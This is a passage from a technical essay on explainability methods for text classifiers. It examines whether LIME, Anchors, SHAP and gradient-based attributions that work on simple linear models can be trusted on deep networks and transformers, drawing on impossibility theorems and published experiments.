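2. On such a classifier, a certain explainer returns something else.
3. If an explainer fails where we can check it, we should not trust it where we cannot.
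4. So we should not trust this explainer on deep models.

In *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, Lopardo and colleagues call theory about simple models a sanity check. They concede that it may be impossible to guarantee how an explainer behaves on a state-of-the-art model, but say that on simple models one can "at least ensure that everything works".

The argument requires an explainer to succeed on a simple classifier before we trust it on a deep model, but there are exceptions, because an explainer can fail for reasons specific to the simple classifier. Gradient methods give every word 0 under the rule that requires "very" and "good", since a tiny change in a word count never changes the output. On a neural network, the gradient may still be informative. SLALOM, the surrogate that Leemann and colleagues designed for transformers, would fail on a linear classifier. It gives one, two and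 three copies of "good" the same score, while the classifier from the five-token review scores them 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. A failure therefore counts against an explainer on deep models only if its cause is also present in them. The vanishing word in Anchors does count, because Anchors masks each occurrence separately for any classifier.

Passing a test on an interpretable classifier is good evidence that an explainer works on deep models only if explainers that fail on deep models also tend to fail the test. Linear classifiers are an easy test. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME. They note that all five recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, but on neural networks for images, all five did about as well as random guessing on the tasks tested.

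Some results carry over because their proofs don't assume a simple classifier. The formula for LIME's limit holds for any bounded classifier, and the exhaustive version of Anchors leaves out words that the classifier ignores, for any classifier that takes TF-IDF vectors as input, apart from the exception noted earlier. But nobody can work out LIME's averages by hand for a deep network, and a transformer rarely ignores a word completely. The results about which words come first need the further assumption that the deep model behaves like a simple one on the altered documents that the explainer uses.

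### Local linearity

The best candidate for this premise is local linearity. If g is the network's score and φ_j is the TF-IDF entry of word j, then for documents z close to x

g(z) ≈ g(x) + Σ_j (∂g/∂φ_j) · (φ_j(z) − φ_j(x)).

Where this approximation is accurate, the network is a linear classifier with coefficients λ_j = ∂g/∂φ_j, so the theorems about linear classifiers apply to it.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a similar general result. If a model is smooth enough, every attribution that satisfies completeness, linearity and a condition called sensitivity equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The paper also cites earlier work that found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks, whose units output the larger of 0 and their input. Different attribution methods largely agree on a linear model, and these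 results are some evidence that they can also agree on deep networks, though the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the remainder.

### Anchors on neural networks

Lopardo and colleagues tested local linearity on feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. For a linear classifier, Anchors adds tokens in order of λ_j v_j, the coefficient times the inverse document frequency. For the networks, they replaced the coefficient with the network's partial derivative and compared each anchor with the same number of words at the top of this ranking. The networks read TF-IDF vectors and were around 90% accurate. Anchors ran ten times on each document that the network classified as positive. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between the two sets of words.

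| Layers | Documents | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | All positive | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | Probability below 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| 3 | Probability below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10 | All positive | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10 | Probability below 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 10 | Probability below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 20 | All positive | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
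| 20 | Probability below 0.85 | – | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 20 | Probability below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

(The paper reports no value where the table has a dash.)

The overlap on all documents is similar to that for logistic regression on restaurant reviews (0.69) and higher on Yelp (0.35) and IMDB (0.32). The ordering theorem holds for logistic regression, so the disagreement there came mostly from ties and from the search. The same is probably true of the networks, with their non-linearity contributing less. Agreement is mostly higher on less confident predictions, where fewer short anchors pass the threshold.

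Lopardo and colleagues call the result surprising because they expected the ranking to follow the gradient times the whole TF-IDF entry, λ_j m_j v_j. But the two products are identical for a word that occurs once. Most words in the restaurant reviews occur once, and the average multiplicity in the Yelp sample is about 1.5, so the experiment provides little evidence about which of the two rankings Anchors follows. It also doesn't show how non-linear the networks were. Ranking the words by the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same reviews would be a useful control. If that ranking predicted the anchors equally well, the networks may have learned something close to a linear classifier.

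Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the gradient ranking predicts Anchors' behaviour for any differentiable classifier, which would make it a faster replacement when the gradient is available. A small invented network shows that this can't hold in general. Let G, S and F be the numbers of times "good", "superb" and "film" occur, all with inverse document frequency 1, and let

score = min(G + S, 1) + 0.01 · F − 0.5.

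A ReLU network can compute this exactly. In the review "good superb film", G + S is 2, so small changes to "good" or "superb" have no effect and their derivatives are 0. The derivative for "film" is 0.01, so under the conjecture, the anchor should be {film}. But {film} has a precision of 0.75, because a quarter of the copies lose both positive words. The actual anchor is {good} or {superb}, each with precision 1. Slightly rounding the bend in the function would make it differentiable everywhere without changing this result.

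The linear approximation fails here because Anchors samples copies that are far from the original document. Each copy masks about half of the tokens outside the anchor, which is more than 60 words in an average Yelp review of 133 words. The approximation would hold for all these copies only if the network were nearly linear over a very large region.

### What changes with a transformer

The argument needs further changes for a transformer, starting with the coefficient. A TF-IDF network has one input number per word, and so one partial derivative per word. A transformer has many partial derivatives per token, one for each number in the token's embedding. It also has no inverse document frequency to multiply by.

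Replacing a word with "UNK" is also no longer equivalent to deleting it, because a transformer processes "UNK" as a token that can affect the tokens around it. Lopardo and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 restaurant reviews with BERT filling the gaps, and found a similarity of 0.83. But BERT only supplied the replacement words, and the classifier was still a three-layer network on TF-IDF vectors.

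The analysis of Anchors also relies on word counts. For a TF-IDF classifier, it makes no difference which of two occurrences of "bad" an anchor keeps. A transformer can treat "bad" as praise in "not bad" and as criticism in "bad service", so one coefficient cannot describe both occurrences. Masking "not" changes the effect of the "bad" that follows it, so the coefficients also depend on which words are missing.

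Leemann and colleagues show that transformers differ from feed-forward networks even when the data follow a linear rule. They generated texts averaging 15 words from a vocabulary of ten words with weights between −1.5 and 1.5, and labelled them according to the sum of the weights. They then tested the trained models on texts that repeated the word "perfect", where each repetition should raise the log odds by the same amount. Two-layer ReLU networks reproduced this increase well, with some estimation error, but BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 gave almost constant outputs, regardless of the number of layers.

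Leemann and colleagues also extend their impossibility result for additive functions from one layer to many. The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which encode each token's position, though the experiments used ordinary models that have them. They conclude that additive explanations of transformers cannot have high fidelity, which is more than the theorem shows. The theorem rules out an exact match on all texts, including repetitions of one token, but an explainer needs only an approximate match on shortened copies of one document.

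The SLALOM paper's results on IMDB are mixed. On a deletion test where lower values are better, LIME scored 0.024 for BERT and SHAP scored 0.026, about as good as SLALOM. LIME's success did not carry over to GPT-2, another transformer, where it scored 0.230 and SHAP scored 0.042. In a separate test that removed up to ten random tokens, SLALOM predicted the model's output with up to 70% less error than the closest competitor.

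In the experiment with "perfect", the data followed a linear rule, but the transformers had learned something else, so an explanation that matched the data's rule would have been wrong about the model. This is also a problem for tests in which researchers train a transformer on data with a known rule and check whether the explainer recovers that rule.

### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible models, some attributions cannot be used to answer basic questions about how the model behaves near the input. The theorem applies to explainers that satisfy completeness and a weak form of linearity. Completeness here means that the attributions sum to the model's output on the input minus its average output on a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs such as the training data or an input of zeros. The weak form of linearity means that when the model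 is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and Integrated Gradients has them under mild conditions on the model. LIME, SmoothGrad and plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

There are also two conditions on the setting:

- The feature can vary continuously around its value, and the baseline sometimes takes values outside the neighbourhood of interest.
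- The class of models contains every function that has the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood and consists of a few linear pieces outside it.

Neural networks of reasonable size usually satisfy the second condition, but linear models do not.

Suppose a user wants to know whether the output rises or falls as feature j increases near x, and decides from the attribution alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the user's worst-case probabilities of being right about a model of each kind. The theorem states that

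specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which a coin toss also achieves.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input x but get the same attribution. In a made-up example with one feature, the input is 0, its neighbourhood runs from −1 to 1, and the baseline is 3. In the neighbourhood, one model is f(t) = t and the other is f(t) = −t. From t = 1, each model follows a straight line to the value −2 at t = 3. By completeness, both get the attribution f(0) − f(3) = 2, although the first is increasing at the input and the second is decreasing.

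Because a worst-case theorem does not show that trained networks behave like this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict which direction of change would raise the output and which features the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tabular data, perhaps because those networks were simpler.

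They also prove an average result for the simple models f(x) = ax^n − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. It states that the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope more than a quarter of the time. (The proof needs the baseline to have mean 0, which the statement omits. With n = 2 and the single baseline value 0.9, the signs differ less than 1% of the time.)

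None of these experiments used text, and the theorem does not directly cover deleting words. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the proof to extend to discrete features with more than a few values, but a word can only be present or absent. The same difficulty can still occur with deletion. The tree that tests for "food", or for "about" and "everything" together, has Shapley values of 2/3 for "food" and 1/6 for each of the other two words. A linear model with those three coefficients has the same Shapley values. Deleting "food" from a review with all three words lowers the linear model's score by 2/3 but leaves the tree's output unchanged, so the Shapley values alone cannot show what deletion would do.

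The theorem does not rule out querying the model directly. For models whose output cannot change too fast, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that enough random queries detect whether a feature matters, with any desired reliability. Their example with ten features takes about 20,000 queries. Questions about deletion need far fewer. One query shows whether deleting a given word changes the class, and 630 queries, compared with the 5,000 copies LIME uses by default, cover every deletion of one or two words from a review with 35 distinct words.

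Other impossibility results rest on different conditions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, but gives a positive result for attributions to groups. *The Attribution Impossibility* starts from the Rashomon property, roughly that equally good models can rank features differently. For example, if "good" and "superb" always occur together in the training data, a linear model with coefficients 2 and 1 fits as well as one with 1 and 2. A ranking of the two words that stays the same for both models must therefore be unfaithful to at least one. This result applies to readable classifiers as much as deep ones, so it is no reason to distrust deep models in particular.

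### LIME and Anchors on the same classifier

Even on a simple classifier, a method's success does not show that its explanation is the only correct one. For the five-token review, LIME gives "good" a weight of 3 and "superb" a weight of 2, while Anchors returns only "superb". Citing their theorem, Mardaoui and Garreau call LIME's explanations of linear models meaningful, and Lopardo and colleagues say the same of Anchors.

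Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran both explainers 100 times on the same reviews and classifiers. They agreed when the rule required a single word, but not on longer rules:

| Rule for a positive prediction | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| "good" | "good" | "good" |
| "good", or "not" and "bad" | all three words, "good" highest | "good" |
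| "very" and "good" | both words equally | both words, or only "good" if "very" occurs five times |
| "not" and "bad", or "very" and "good" | all four words equally | depends on how often "very" occurs |

On reviews that contained all the words in each rule, Anchors gave the same explanation for the first two rules, so a user could not tell them apart. For a logistic model with coefficient 5 for "good", −1 for "love" and 0 for all other words, LIME gave weight to both words and Anchors returned only "good". Lopardo and Garreau consider LIME more informative here, which is true if the user wants to know every word the model uses, but "good" is enough for a user who wants to know what secures the positive prediction.

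### Was the correct answer fixed in advance?

Lopardo and Garreau compared the explainers on logistic models by measuring how well each one found the words with the largest λ_j φ_j, the coefficient times the full TF-IDF entry. They write that this product ranks the words "unambiguously". Anchors scored 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB, and LIME did better. The analysis of Anchors used λ_j v_j instead, which ignores how many times a word occurs in the document.

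For the five-token review, the choice of ranking decides which explainer is right. The top word is "good" by λ_j φ_j, which favors LIME, but "superb" by λ_j v_j, which favors Anchors. Each explainer does best on the ranking that its own theorem predicts. Using λ_j v_j to check whether the theorem describes the software is legitimate, but agreement with that ranking does not show that the ranking is a good explanation. Lopardo and colleagues had expected a different ranking for neural networks, so for linear models the standard for "meaningful" seems to have come at least partly from the result.

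For word rules, they did state a standard beforehand, asking whether Anchors will highlight the important words when we know with certainty which words those are. Anchors fails this standard when it drops "very" from the explanation. They nevertheless list the result as proof that Anchors gives meaningful explanations of simple rules, while noting that it can omit words that occur too often. Lopardo and Garreau call the same behaviour surprising and undesirable.

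Some weaker standards would not favour either explainer on the five-token review. One is that no word with a negative coefficient may appear as evidence for a positive prediction. Both explainers meet this standard, but so would many other explainers.

Whether carry-over matters also depends on the standard an explanation has to meet. If it only needs high precision, results on simple classifiers are unnecessary, because we can estimate precision on the deep model itself by sampling. But if it has to name the words in the model's rule, we usually can't check it directly on a deep model, because nobody knows the rule.
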